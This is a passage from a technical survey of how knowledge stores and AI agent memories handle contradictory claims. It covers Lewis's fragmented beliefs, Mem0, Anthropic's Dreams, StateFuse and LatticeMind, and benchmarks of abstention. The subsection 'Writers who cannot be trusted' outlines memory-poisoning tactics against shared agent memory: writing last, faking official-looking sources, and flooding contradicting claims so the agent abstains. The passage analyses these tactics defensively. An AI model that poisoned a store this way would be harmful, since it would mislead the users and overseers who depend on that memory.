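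The philosopher David Lewis thought that human beliefs already come in parts. *Logic for Equivocators* gives an example from his own beliefs. He used to think that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These cannot all be true, yet Lewis did not believe everything, or even the conjunction of the three. He explained this by saying that his beliefs formed overlapping fragments, and that different fragments guided him in different situations. Each of the three beliefs belonged to some fragment, but no fragment contained all three. When he finally put them together, he changed his mind and concluded that the street and the railway both ran roughly from northeast to southwest.

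So Lewis could keep classical logic inside each fragment and still deny that his beliefs implied everything. He treated inconsistent stories similarly. According to *Truth in Fiction*, a reader should extract consistent stories from an inconsistent one, because otherwise "everything comes out true in it indiscriminately".

Philosophers disagree about whether minds are really fragmented in this way. Egan (2021), in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, argues that fragments help explain how someone can have information available for one purpose and not another. He also says more work is needed on how to build such models and how to judge fragmented believers. Norby, in *Against fragmentation*, argues that appealing to fragments makes theories of belief no more accurate or explanatory. This objection has little force against a knowledge store, because its builder can create and inspect the fragments.

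In *Fragmentation and the Preface Paradox*, Lai (2025) uses fragmentation to argue that the author in the preface paradox has no inconsistent rational beliefs. That defence would be harder to make for an agent that can load all 301 entries at once. Such an agent would need something to keep the entries apart in order to reason in fragments.

### Letting chosen conclusions cross

Keeping entries apart can prevent the agent from combining them when it needs to. For example, if one microtheory records that Ana takes warfarin and another that a doctor has prescribed her aspirin, an agent that reasons in one microtheory at a time cannot warn that the drugs interact, even though the entries are consistent.

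Maximal consistent subsets reduce this problem, since claims not involved in any conflict belong to every subset and the agent can always combine them. It loses only combinations that use opposite sides of a dispute. The agent loses far more combinations under preservationism, which the logicians Ray Jennings and Peter Schotch developed. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, the agent finds the smallest number of consistent parts into which it can divide the store. It accepts a conclusion if every division into that many parts includes at least one part that implies it.

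A store that holds both "Ana is allergic" and "Ana is not allergic" must be divided into two consistent parts. The agent can then assert each entry, but not their conjunction. If the store also holds two undisputed entries, that Ben has surgery on Tuesday and that Ben takes insulin, one permissible division puts the surgery with "Ana is allergic" and the insulin with "Ana is not allergic". Neither part then implies that Ben has surgery on Tuesday and takes insulin, so the agent cannot conclude it, even though the dispute is only about Ana.

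The method does better when a conflict arises only from several entries combined. Any two of the three notes about the nurses' shifts were compatible, but the three together were not. Any division into two parts must put at least two of the notes in the same part, so the agent can conclude that at least two of the three are true.

Bryson Brown and Graham Priest proposed a more flexible arrangement in 2004, which they call chunk and permeate. The store consists of consistent chunks, and for each pair of chunks a rule determines which kinds of statement may pass from one to the other. Their model was the early calculus, which treated an infinitely small quantity as different from zero at one step and equal to zero at the next. To find the slope of x², a mathematician took a tiny increase h and calculated:

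((x + h)² − x²) / h = 2x + h

The mathematician divided by h, which requires that h is not zero, then set h to zero and got the correct slope, 2x. In Brown and Priest's reconstruction, the first chunk contains "h is not zero" and the second contains "h is zero". Only the equation for the slope may pass from the first chunk to the second. Neither chunk contains both claims about h, so nobody can derive an arbitrary conclusion from them.

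In general, the agent begins with all the classical consequences of each chunk. It then adds to each chunk whatever the rules let in from the others, works out the new consequences, and repeats. If Cᵢⁿ is the content of chunk i after n rounds, ρ(j, i) is the set of statements that may pass from chunk j to chunk i, and Cn gives all classical consequences, then:

Cᵢⁿ⁺¹ = Cn(Cᵢⁿ ∪ the statements in Cⱼⁿ ∩ ρ(j, i), for every chunk j)

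The agent takes its answers from one chunk that the builder has chosen for output.

For the clinic, that could be a prescribing chunk with the drug interaction rules. Statements about which drugs a patient takes could enter it from every other chunk, so the statements about warfarin and aspirin would both be there and trigger the warning. Statements about whether Ana is allergic could not enter. However, the chunk with her intake form implies "Ana needs a different antibiotic", and that statement could enter, so the prescriber would see it.

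The result depends on the rules for what can cross between chunks, which someone has to write in advance. The agent misses unforeseen interactions if the rules are too strict, but rules that are too generous may admit both a statement and its denial. Suppose the hospital's chunk contained a rule that patients without an allergy do not need a different antibiotic. The prescribing chunk could then receive the conclusions that a patient does and does not need one. Because the agent reasons classically there, it would follow that every drug is both safe and unsafe for every patient. A builder has to show that the output chunk stays consistent, or check it each time something crosses.

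A conclusion that crosses from one part of the store to another also doesn't show that its source is disputed. The prescriber sees that Ana needs a different antibiotic, but not that this advice depends on a form that the hospital record contradicts. De Kleer's labels would fix this if each statement kept its label when it crossed, because the label {form} would show which source to question.

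## Mem0 and Anthropic's Dreams: overwriting and accumulating in deployed memory

De Kleer's labels and Brown and Priest's chunks need entries that a program can reason with. Many commercial agent memories hold short English sentences instead, and a language model determines how to handle conflicts between them. Qin and Lu classed one such product, Mem0, as a memory that overwrites, which was accurate until April 2026. Since then, Mem0 has added new memories without overwriting old ones. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, lets contradictions build up while its agents work and clears them later in a background job called a dream.

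### Four operations and a missing allergy

*Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025) describes the original design. After each exchange between a user and an assistant, a language model (GPT-4o-mini in the paper's tests) reads the exchange, a summary of the conversation and the last ten messages, and writes down the facts worth keeping. For each fact, the program fetches the ten stored memories closest to it in meaning. The model compares the fact with them and chooses to add it, update a memory, delete a memory or do nothing.

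Suppose the store already contains "Ana is allergic to penicillin" from her intake form, and the assistant now reads the hospital record.

| Operation | When the model should choose it | What the store then contains about the allergy |
|---|---|---|
| Add | The store has nothing similar | Both claims |
| Update | The new fact adds to an existing memory | "Not allergic" |
| Delete | The new fact contradicts a memory | Nothing |
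| Do nothing | The store already has the fact, or it is irrelevant | "Allergic" |

When a new fact contradicts a stored memory, the model is supposed to choose deletion. The Mem0 paper's algorithm then removes the stored memory and goes on to the next fact without storing the new one, so neither claim remains. The update prompt that Mem0 published for developers includes an example with the same result. The store contains "Loves cheese pizza", the new fact is "Dislikes cheese pizza", and the correct output has no memory about pizza. A model could add the new claim as a separate step, but the example does not do so.

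In Belnap's terms, the store ends up with a gap where it should have a glut, as if nobody had mentioned penicillin. A doctor who searched it for Ana's drug allergies would find none and would have no reason to look for the form.

The model might also update the old memory, because the same prompt calls for an update when the stored information on the topic is "totally different". In the paper's algorithm, an update replaces the old memory only if the new fact contains more information. If the form's entry were "Ana is allergic to penicillin and had a rash in 2009", the shorter hospital entry might not replace it, and the store would lose the hospital's claim instead.

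If the search misses the form's entry, the model adds the hospital's claim without detecting the conflict. Chhikara and colleagues seem to have expected some contradictions to remain in memory, since their prompt for answering questions includes a rule to prefer the most recent memory.

A developer who logs updates can recover the form's claim, because each update returns the old text along with the new. But the agent searches only the current memories, so it can't tell that there was a disagreement.

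Chhikara and colleagues also tested a version that stores facts as links in a graph and marks a contradicted link as invalid instead of removing it. On LoCoMo, the long-conversation test also used for Kumiho, the graph version did slightly better than the version without a graph on questions about time (58.1% against 55.5%) and worse on questions that require information from several sessions (47.2% against 51.2%). The two versions differ in much more than how they treat old claims, so this is weak evidence for keeping those claims.

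### Keeping both and searching harder

Mem0 explains in *Introducing The Token-Efficient Memory Algorithm* (2026) that its updates sometimes erased important details and its deletions sometimes removed information that mattered later. Its example is a user who moves from New York to San Francisco. An assistant that has replaced the old city with the new one can't tell what the user means by "my old neighbourhood".

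The new design uses one model call to extract facts and stores each as a separate memory. *Mem0* (2026), an independent review of the open-source code, confirms that the routine for storing conversations no longer updates or deletes anything. Developers can still do both with explicit commands.

Both claims about Ana now stay in the store, and the system has to choose between them when somebody asks. The search ranks memories by how well their meaning, keywords and names match the question. In May 2026, Mem0 added time-based ranking to its hosted service, which records when an event happened and whether it is still going on. But according to Mem0's *Memory Evaluation*, similarity in meaning always outweighs the dates. "Ana is allergic to penicillin" and "Ana is not allergic to penicillin" are about equally relevant to a question about her allergies, so the search will probably return both.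 The model that writes the answer then has to detect the conflict and mention it.

That model may also lack the information to judge the conflict. The code review found that the default open-source records do not show which message a memory came from. Unless the extracted sentence mentions the intake form, the store keeps what Ana reported without recording where she reported it.

Several newer features hide older claims again. The model can link a memory to earlier ones when extracting it, and Mem0's *SDK & Tools* (2026) describes a chain from each memory to those it superseded. A search can return only the latest memory in each chain. Much like Kumiho's tags, this gives the agent a single current view while keeping the history, but a model again decides at write time which claim replaces which.

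The links also matter when somebody deletes a memory. If the hospital filed another patient's result under Ana's name, the clinic should delete the hospital's claim and make the form's claim current again. Mem0 restores the earlier claim by default. A developer can choose to delete the whole chain instead. That suits a user who wants the assistant to forget a subject, but here it would erase the record of Ana's allergy.

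Since version 2.2.0, Mem0 has also let a model write a profile of each user from the stored memories, with fields the developer chooses. If the only field for penicillin is "allergic: yes or no", an agent that reads just the profile won't see the dispute, even though both memories are still in the store. The developer could avoid this by adding a field for disputed claims.

Another optional feature multiplies each memory's score by a factor between 0.3 and 1.5, favouring memories that searches have returned recently. Mem0's *Highlights* (2026) notes that frequently used facts therefore rise in the ranking. Frequent use is a poor guide to which of two conflicting claims is right. If nurses had looked up Ana's allergy every month before the hospital record arrived, the form's claim would start with an advantage unrelated to the evidence.

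### Where the higher scores came from

Mem0 reports much better results for the new design on LoCoMo and on LongMemEval, which tests memory over many chats and includes facts that change.

| Test | Old design | New design, at launch | New design, current figure | Tokens per question | Median latency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo | 71.4 | 91.6 | 92.5 | 6,956 | 0.88 s |
| LongMemEval | 67.8 | 93.4 | 94.4 | 6,787 | 1.09 s |

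A mid-2026 copy of Mem0's README lists a LongMemEval score of 94.8. A language model grades the answers, which Mem0 estimates makes scores uncertain by about one point either way, so the differences between the new figures mean little. All the figures for the new design come from the hosted service, which has features the open-source version lacks.

A gain of more than 20 points is far too large to be noise, but Mem0 changed extraction, storage and search together. The largest improvement on LongMemEval, from 46.4 to 98.2, was on questions about what the assistant had said. That improvement has little to do with whether a new memory overwrites an old one, because the old design often ignored the assistant's statements and the new one stores them.

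The search is also easier. Mem0 tested the new design with up to 200 memories per question, or about 7,000 tokens. In the 2025 paper, 7,000 tokens was the average size of the entire Mem0 store for a LoCoMo conversation. The new store is larger because nothing is removed from it, but the model still receives a large part of it. Mem0's *Platform*, a guide for customers moving to the new design, gives no token count for the old one, so readers cannot tell whether the comparison used equal amounts of text.

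The best evidence for accumulation is the improvement on LongMemEval's questions about time, from 51% to 93% at launch, before Mem0 added its ranking by time. No search can answer "Where did I live before San Francisco?" if the store has deleted New York. The new extraction prompt could also explain the improvement, because it tells the model to convert phrases such as "last week" into dates. On questions about facts that had changed, the score rose by only 14.1 points, the second-smallest gain of the six categories. Mem0 acknowledges that such questions are difficult for a store that only adds facts, because a search can return old facts alongside the new ones.

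Mem0 credits the gains to all the changes together. To measure the effect of accumulation alone, someone would have to run the new extraction and search with overwriting switched back on.

A third test, BEAM, has a category for resolving contradictions. Mem0's new design scores 35.7 out of 100 there when the conversation history is a million tokens long, the lowest of its ten categories, and 32.5 at ten million. Mem0 lists no BEAM scores for the old design, so the redesign may still have helped. But keeping both claims is evidently not enough for a system to handle the conflict well.

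### What remains after a dream

Agents on Anthropic's Managed Agents service keep their memories as files and edit them as they work. Over many sessions, the files accumulate duplicates, outdated entries and contradictions. Anthropic's *Dreams* describes a job that cleans them up. A developer supplies a memory store and the transcripts of 1 to 100 past sessions, and chooses a Claude model. The job copies the store, and the model merges duplicates, replaces contradicted or outdated entries with the latest value, and adds patterns it has found across the sessions. The job usually takes a few minutes to a few hours.

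The job never changes the original store. The developer can inspect the new one, then attach it to future sessions or delete it. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) announced the feature in May, with an option to apply changes automatically, without review. Dreams was still a research preview late in the year. Anthropic lists it as ineligible for use under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, so the clinic is only an illustration.

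Suppose the clinic's store contains both claims about Ana and the clinic runs a dream every Sunday. If the hospital record arrived after the form, the dream should produce a new store with only the later claim, "Ana is not allergic to penicillin". Until Sunday, an agent that reads the store may find either claim or both. A belief base can also be inconsistent for a while, but Anthropic's agents keep drawing conclusions from the store while it is inconsistent.

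What a later reader can learn about the disagreement depends on which records they can open:

- The new store contains only the hospital's claim, unless the model chose to mention the conflict.
- The original store still contains the form's claim. The reader has to compare the two stores to find out that it is missing from the new one.
- The transcript of the dream remains available after the job ends, and it may show the model reading both claims and replacing one.
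- The transcripts of past sessions show where each claim came from, as long as nobody has deleted them.

An agent that starts its next session with only the new store is in the same position as after a silent overwrite. A person investigating a wrong prescription is much better off, if they know there is something to look for. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* adds that a log records which agent and session each memory came from, and that developers can restore earlier versions. If a dream rewrote an entry, though, the log may identify the dream rather than the session in which the agent read Ana's form.

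The clinic would have more stores to search if each new store became the input for the next dream. After a year of weekly dreams, it would have 52 new stores, and the form's claim would appear only in stores from before the dream that replaced it. If the clinic deleted old stores, it would have to search the transcripts for the claim.

Reviewing the output is a limited safeguard. Someone who reads only the new store sees an ordinary statement that Ana is not allergic. Comparing it with the original would reveal the change, but the model also merges and reorganises entries, so the reviewer would have to find it among many harmless edits.

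The developer can reduce the risk with written instructions for the job. Anthropic suggests naming content that the model should preserve, though it warns that commands to change a particular sentence usually have no effect. The clinic could tell the model to keep every reported drug allergy with its source, even if another entry contradicts it. The clinic would still need to test whether the model did so.

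### Paying at each write, each question or each week

The three designs do their work at different times. The table uses LoCoMo for Mem0's token counts.

| | Mem0, old design | Mem0, new design | Dreams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storing a conversation | Two model passes, about 2 seconds | One model pass, about 1 second | The agent edits its own files |
| Answering a question | 1,764 tokens of memories (2025 paper) | 6,956 tokens of memories | The agent reads its files |
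| Separate maintenance | None required | Optional clean-up | A job lasting minutes to hours |

Removing the comparison with old memories roughly halved Mem0's writing time, though the time-aware ranking has since added another pass over each new memory, which can run in the background. The answering model now receives about four times as much text as in the 2025 tests. Mem0 chose that amount, and accumulation does not strictly require it. Mem0 also reports results for a limit of 50 memories, which takes about 1,700 tokens, roughly the same as in 2025. But a lower limit is more likely to leave out one of two conflicting claims, and the model then cannot detect the conflict.

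A store that only adds also keeps growing. Mem0's guide suggests expiry dates or periodic clean-ups for customers who need to limit its size. Some of the company's newer plug-ins also include a "dream" command that merges duplicates and resolves contradictions. Any of these could remove the older claims that the redesign was meant to protect.

Anthropic charges for a dream by the token, and the cost grows roughly in proportion to the number and length of the sessions. Reading 100 sessions once, each as long as a LoCoMo conversation (about 26,000 tokens), would take 2.6 million tokens, about as much text as Mem0's new design retrieves for 370 questions. This may be cheap for a busy agent, but most of those tokens go to sessions that contain no contradiction.

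The design that needs the least computation therefore depends on how often people ask about what the agent has stored. Clinic staff may record an allergy once and check it dozens of times, so comparing the new claim with the old ones when it arrives adds little computation per question. With the same model call, the agent could keep both claims and mark them as conflicting instead of deleting one, so that later readers would not have to rediscover the conflict.

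## StateFuse and LatticeMind: agent memories that keep the losing claim

Two research systems from the summer of 2026, StateFuse and LatticeMind, keep both claims when two conflict, and record the conflict. StateFuse leaves it unresolved until somebody needs an answer. LatticeMind picks a winner when a new claim arrives, but keeps the losing claim and labels it. Both are for teams of AI agents that share a memory and may contradict one another because they work in parallel from different sources.

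### A log that agents can extend but not edit

In *StateFuse*, Volkov, Li and Luo (2026) build an agent memory around a permanent log. An agent can add a claim, a retraction of an earlier claim, a pointer to evidence or a note of a decision, but it can't change or delete an entry. Each claim has a date, a confidence level and links to its evidence.

If two agents have worked on separate copies of the log, StateFuse merges the copies by set union, keeping every entry from both. The order of merging makes no difference, and merging the same copy twice changes nothing. Belnap's marks behave the same way. Volkov and colleagues acknowledge that database engineers already used this kind of merging. Their contribution is a set of rules for deriving an answer from the log.

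In their example, an agent's task splits into two branches. One records a project's deadline as 25 March 2026 and the other as 26 March. After the merge, a program drops any retracted claims and groups the rest by subject and field. It finds two dates for one deadline and creates a conflict object that lists both claims. This object serves the same purpose as Belnap's value *both*, and it also records where each claim came from.

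A separate program, the resolver, then prepares the view that the agent acts on. It can choose 25 March, choose 26 March, or abstain and pass the conflict to the agent, but it cannot change the log. If a planner acts on 25 March, it can record that decision, and the next agent will still find both dates. The resolver can be a language model, but StateFuse accepts its choice only if it is one of the listed claims. If the model returned 27 March, the conflict would remain unresolved.

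The builder decides whether each field can have several values at once and which spellings of a value count as the same. A project has one deadline, but a patient can take several drugs. "Penicillin" and "amoxicillin" would therefore not conflict in a list of current medications, though they do under Wang's definition of a contradiction. StateFuse only compares values of the same field, so it would create no conflict object for the three notes about the nurses' shifts, because each note is about a different pair of nurses.

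The log grows with every entry, so StateFuse can compact it. Compaction preserves the current view, including open conflicts, but not the full history. A clinic that wanted to know years later why someone had retracted a claim would need an uncompacted copy.

### Two ways to retract a claim

Every claim in StateFuse has two labels. One identifies that particular entry. The other depends only on the claim's content, so two agents that independently record the same deadline produce the same label. Either label can be used to specify what is being retracted.

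The difference matters if Ana's intake form and her mother both reported a penicillin allergy. If Ana phones to withdraw what she wrote, the agent should retract the form's claim by its identifier, which leaves her mother's report in force. The agent could not do this with Belnap's four values. If the clinic instead establishes that Ana never had the allergy, it can retract the claim by content, which removes both reports and any copy that arrives later from an agent whose log has not yet merged.

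Volkov and colleagues compared retraction by content with retraction by identifier on 13 correction tasks. The first recovered the right value in all 13, and the second in 10. The failures occurred when the agent didn't have the identifier of the claim it needed to retract, so they follow almost directly from how the method is defined. The test confirms that the software works as designed, but it doesn't show how often real agents lack an identifier.

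Retraction by content also has a drawback that the test does not cover. Under the paper's formal definition, such a retraction suppresses every matching claim, including any that arrive later, and the paper lists no operation for lifting it. Suppose the clinic retracts "Ana is allergic to penicillin" by content in 2026, and she develops an allergy in 2030. A nurse's new report would match the old claim, so StateFuse would leave it out of the current view. A builder could prevent this by including the time period in the claim.

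### Ninety-two correct answers for one error

For their main test, Volkov and colleagues used 282 questions about conflicting facts from MemoryAgentBench. They compared StateFuse with simpler memories, including an overwriting one that kept only the latest value and a multi-value list that kept every current value of a field. They also compared two policies, one that always answers and a cautious one that abstains when the competing claims are close. The paper gives percentages, which correspond to these counts:

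| Memory | Policy | Right | Wrong | Unanswered | Conflicts shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StateFuse or multi-value list | Always answers | 275 (97.5%) | 7 (2.5%) | 0 | All |
| StateFuse or multi-value list | Cautious | 183 (64.9%) | 6 (2.1%) | 93 | All |
| Overwriting | Always answers | 275 (97.5%) | 7 (2.5%) | 0 | None |

Keeping the conflicts did not affect accuracy, but abstaining had a large effect. By abstaining, the cautious policy lost 92 correct answers and avoided only one error.

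The cautious policy also chose badly which questions to skip. The system would have got only one of the 93 skipped questions wrong, while skipping 93 at random would have avoided two errors on average. The error rate among the questions it did answer rose from 2.5% to 3.2%. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) measures this skill by the share of skipped questions that the system would have got wrong. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) calls the skipped questions that it would have got right "lost value".

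The result is less surprising given how the questions were made. In *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions*, Hu, Wang and McAuley (2025) paired true statements with ones rewritten to contradict them, and always put the rewritten one later. They also instructed the agent to prefer later information. Pakhomov and Nijkamp could answer 94% of the questions that need only one fact just by looking up the latest statement. When they kept the earliest statement instead, they got wrong 526 of the 642 questions that the latest-statement rule had answered correctly.

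So the latest fact is usually right in this test, and a memory that overwrites earlier facts loses almost nothing. The cautious resolver treated a third of the questions as open, although the benchmark's rule had already settled nearly all of them. The ratio of 92 to one is therefore a poor guide to what is lost by abstaining when dates do not settle the question.

Yang, Schonlau and Sucholutsky (2026) built a test of that kind in *Selective QA over Conflicting Multi-Source Personal Memory*. They simulated a month in the lives of 480 people and described each month in five records, including a planner, a daily self-report and a device log. Each record had its own typical faults. The planner, for instance, tended to overstate how much the person exercised. Their best program learned each source's typical errors from labelled examples and abstained when its two leading answers were too close.

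That program got 80.3% right when it answered every question. When it could abstain, it answered 78.3% of the questions and got 85.3% of those right. Out of 1,000 questions, abstaining would lose about 135 correct answers and avoid about 82 errors. About 38% of the answers it withheld would have been wrong, compared with 1% in the StateFuse test. Language models that chose when to skip a question gained less than two percentage points of accuracy.

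Whether a trade like this is worthwhile depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. In Yang and colleagues' test, caution is worthwhile once a wrong answer is a little over two and a half times as bad as an unanswered question. In the StateFuse test, a wrong answer must be more than 93 times as bad. A missed penicillin allergy might well pass even that threshold, but a wrong opening time would not. An agent should therefore be able to set its caution separately for each kind of question, which StateFuse allows because the resolver is separate from the log.

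### Separating preservation from abstention

Volkov and colleagues also ran 50 synthetic tasks in which an agent had to act on what was in its memory. Every memory had the same allowance for checking facts before the agent acted, and the agent averaged 2.4 tool calls per task.

| Memory | Success before checking | Success after checking | Confidently wrong after checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps conflicts, may abstain | 80% | 100% | 0% |
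| Keeps conflicts, always picks a claim | 60% | 80% | 20% |
| Overwrites | 40% | 60% | 40% |

The two memories that never abstain differ only in whether they keep conflicting claims. Keeping them raised success from 60% to 80%, presumably because the resolver could weigh all the claims instead of taking the latest. Allowing abstention then raised success to 100%. Each change added ten successful tasks, but abstention depends on keeping the conflicting claims. A memory that overwrites them has only one value left and no record of a dispute, so it has no basis for abstaining.

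Unlike the benchmark questions, which penalise caution, these tasks favour it. The paper counts an abstention as correct on tasks that are ambiguous by design, so some of the gain may come from declining to answer them. Every success rate is a multiple of 20%, which would fit five kinds of task with ten copies of each. If so, each 20-point difference comes from a single kind of task.

The multi-value list did exactly as well as StateFuse under both policies, and so did a raw log that kept every claim without marking the conflicts. Volkov and colleagues accept that their results show no gain in accuracy over a good list of values. They base their case for StateFuse on how it handles corrections and audits. A builder who needs only to preserve conflicts and abstain can use the list.

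### Picking a winner on arrival

In *LatticeMind*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) object to leaving conflicts open because agents then have to settle the same disagreement each time a question comes up. Their memory system labels each claim as proposed, confirmed, contested or superseded. New claims start as proposed. A simple program uses rules to look for conflicts, such as two plans that book the same resource at overlapping times, and a language model handles those the rules cannot settle.

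The model first classifies the conflict. In the paper's example, agent A reads a company's current approval policy, agent B reads an outdated note about the old one, and agent C proposes a software release at a time when another is due. A and B disagree about a fact, so the model confirms A's claim and marks B's as contested or superseded. C's proposal conflicts only with another plan, so both plans stay in the memory and the agents plan again.

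For software projects, LatticeMind replaces most of the model's judgment with a table of weights. A change to the code scores 60, a person's note scores 12 and an observation marked as stale scores 4. Anything tied to a recorded code change gets 40 more. The higher score wins, and the newer claim wins a tie. The model decides only if neither score nor age settles the conflict. The software version also stores the branch and environment with each claim, so a test server and a live server can have different settings without appearing to conflict.

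The losing claim's label affects who will see it. Contested claims appear in the view that agents read, but superseded ones do not. If the model marks the claim on Ana's form as contested, a doctor who consults the memory will learn of the reported allergy, but if the model marks it as superseded, the doctor will see only "not allergic". The form's claim would still be in the store, but somebody would have to know to look for it. A superseded claim can also never return to another status, so if the hospital had filed another patient's result under Ana's name, the agent would have to enter the allergy again as a new claim.

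A good reason to keep outdated claims out of a model's view, though, is that it may repeat them. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) gave two small open-weight models 74 questions from MemoryAgentBench, each with four statements to read. When the four were the latest fact and three unrelated ones, both models answered every question correctly. Replacing one unrelated statement with the outdated version of the fact cut accuracy to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8% for Qwen3-14B. All 50 wrong answers across the two models gave the outdated value, although the prompt explained that later statements replace earlier ones.

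Some of this effect may come from the models' training, because the outdated values are often true in the real world. For example, Beaumarchais did write *The Marriage of Figaro*, but the benchmark's updated answer is Thomas Kyd. Even so, a program that chooses answers by rule, as in the StateFuse tests, avoids a problem that a language model may have when it reads both claims. Poikarayil and colleagues recommend marking old facts as inactive and keeping their provenance. A status label does that, if the agent can still reach the old fact when it needs to.

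### What 75 examples show about keeping losers

Zhou and colleagues tested LatticeMind on 75 examples from *ConflictBank*, a collection that Su, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built by taking facts from Wikidata, inventing claims that contradicted them, and having a language model write a supporting text for each fact and claim. Three agents each read one source, and the system then had to pick the correct answer. Zhou and colleagues renamed the sources Source A, B and C so that the system couldn't simply trust whichever one had an official name.

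LatticeMind answered 97% of the 75 questions correctly. A majority vote got 61%, the best result among methods that combined the agents' answers without a memory. A single agent that read all three sources got 63%, and a debate between agents got 45%. The size of LatticeMind's lead is uncertain with so few questions, but the gap of 27 questions between it and the majority vote is far too large to be chance.

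However, the test provides little evidence about whether keeping losing claims is useful. The correct answer to every question is the winning claim, and no later event shows that claim to be wrong. The answering model isn't shown superseded claims, so a version of LatticeMind that deleted them would have given it the same text and presumably got the same score.

In their ablations, Zhou and colleagues removed one part of the system at a time. On 50 examples, accuracy fell from 96% to 84% without the rule-based checker (p = 0.07) and to 82% without the model that settles conflicts (p = 0.04). Only the second drop was statistically significant. No version kept both of these parts and discarded the losing claims, so the ablations don't show whether keeping those claims improves accuracy.

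The two ablations also overlap more than they seem to. The model acts only on conflicts that the checker finds, so removing either part stops LatticeMind from resolving any conflicts. With either part removed, it still got more than 80% right, well above the majority vote's 61% on the larger sample. Much of its lead therefore seems to come from something other than choosing between conflicting claims, perhaps from how it presents the claims to the answering model.

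The order of the sources is another possible explanation. Zhou and colleagues kept it the same in every example, so a model that tended to favour one position could have benefited. They reply that LatticeMind lost only two points when the source names were hidden, while the other methods lost 8 to 15. This shows that LatticeMind did not depend on the names, but the order could still explain the result because it stayed the same whether the names were visible or not. Shuffling the sources would settle the question.

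Some of ConflictBank's rival claims aren't contradictions either. One type describes a different person with the same name, and another gives a fact a future date. If the 75 examples include such cases, a memory could get a perfect score by labelling a claim as defeated when it should have stored it as true of someone else or of another time.

On planning tasks, where the difficulty is finding a workable plan and not deciding whom to trust, the results were mixed:

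| Test (number of tasks) | LatticeMind | Same agents, no conflict handling | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar scheduling (15) | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.87 (debate and judge) |
| PlanBench (15) | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.47 (no conflict handling) |
| TravelPlanner (10) | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.97 (single agent) |
| Job-shop scheduling (10) | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 (single agent) |

LatticeMind beat the version without conflict handling on three of the four, but by only one or two tasks each time. On travel planning, a single agent already met nearly all the constraints, so LatticeMind's additional agents had little left to improve.

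### Tests that need the old claim

LatticeMind's software test comes closer to measuring the value of keeping history. Agents answered questions about a project from a short summary of its past, and LatticeMind scored 0.83 overall against 0.70 for the best ordinary summary. The two tied on questions about the project's current state, but LatticeMind did better on which change had introduced a feature (0.81 against 0.61) and on the order of events (0.77 against 0.38). Keeping history should help with those questions, although the two methods also differ in other ways. On a replay of real code changes, LatticeMind scored 0.51, below the 0.61 of a one-pass summary.

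Qin and Lu's retraction test is more direct because the winning claim turns out to be wrong. P-Mem always passed it. Graphiti, a memory that stores facts in a graph with the dates when they hold, also kept the displaced value but never recovered it, because it marked the old fact as no longer valid and had no operation for reopening it. LatticeMind has the same problem because its rule is that a superseded claim stays superseded, so keeping the losing claim isn't enough unless the agent can also reinstate it.

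Qin and Lu also tested conflicts that the available evidence could not yet settle. Two reports gave different locations for an object, eight unrelated events followed, and then a check showed which report was right. P-Mem flagged the conflict every time before the check and gave the right location 97.9% of the time afterwards. A small language model working from an archive of every report flagged the conflict almost as often (96.4%), but gave the right location only 57.1% of the time after the check. The archive contained all the necessary evidence but no record that the conflict had been settled.

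This qualifies the StateFuse result that a raw log did as well as anything else, because a fixed program read the log in that test. If a language model has to read the log, recording which conflicts are open and which are closed seems to make a considerable difference.

### Conflicts that never reach the store

A memory can keep only the claims that agents write to it. In *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) planted 73 numerical conflicts in the documents for 11 business reviews, for example by changing a company's revenue in some files but not others. When a lead agent had to divide the documents among workers, the team read both figures in 68.7% of cases, compared with 50.2% for an agent working alone. But the team's final reports flagged 13.2% of the conflicts, compared with 16.2% for the single agent.

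Most of the loss happened when the workers reported back. They passed on both figures for only 35.2% of the pairs they had read between them. A worker that sees only one revenue figure has no reason to think it remarkable, so it may leave the figure out of an accurate summary. The team did better than the single agent when one worker read both figures (34.2% against 22.5%), and worse when different workers read them (10.0% against 18.9%).

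Having workers write claims straight into a shared log might help, but only if they record figures that seem unimportant at the time. Zhou and colleagues found a similar weakness when they trained models to do LatticeMind's steps on software projects. The models compared claims and updated the memory perfectly, but scored only 0.30 on average at extracting claims from notes.

### Writers who cannot be trusted

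Some of the agents or documents that write to a shared memory may be careless or hostile. If the newest claim wins, a hostile writer only has to write last, and a memory that overwrites old claims can't recover the true one. Choosing claims by evidence makes this harder. But on ConflictBank, LatticeMind's model judges evidence partly by how a source describes itself, so a hostile writer could give a false claim more weight by making its source look official or recent.

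A memory that abstains has a different weakness. A hostile writer can stop the agent from answering by adding a contradicting claim that looks about as strong as the existing one. Doing this to enough entries could make the whole store useless, even if it never returned a false answer. In StateFuse, a retraction by content could do more harm, because one entry hides every matching claim from every source.

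StateFuse can check signatures and reject writers whose access has been revoked. Volkov and colleagues point out that it has no defence against spam, and that a valid signature does not make a claim true. A builder can reduce the danger by limiting who may retract or dispute each kind of claim, and by counting repeated claims from one writer only once. Once the clinic knows which writer to distrust, it can use the permanent log to find all of that writer's claims and retract them by identifier, which leaves matching claims from honest sources in place.

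## What language models do with conflicting records

Keeping conflicting records helps only if the model that reads them responds sensibly. In Ana's case, a sensible model would tell the doctor that the intake form and the hospital record conflict, and suggest a skin test before anyone prescribes penicillin. But a model might pick one record without comment, or mention the conflict and then ignore it in its advice.

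### Requests with no single right answer

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer*, tested how language models handle conflicting memories using TANGLE, a benchmark of 541 invented cases. Each case gives a model 8 to 11 memories about a person, six distractors (memories about the same area of life that are irrelevant to the conflict) and an ordinary request for help. The memories do not determine a single right answer.

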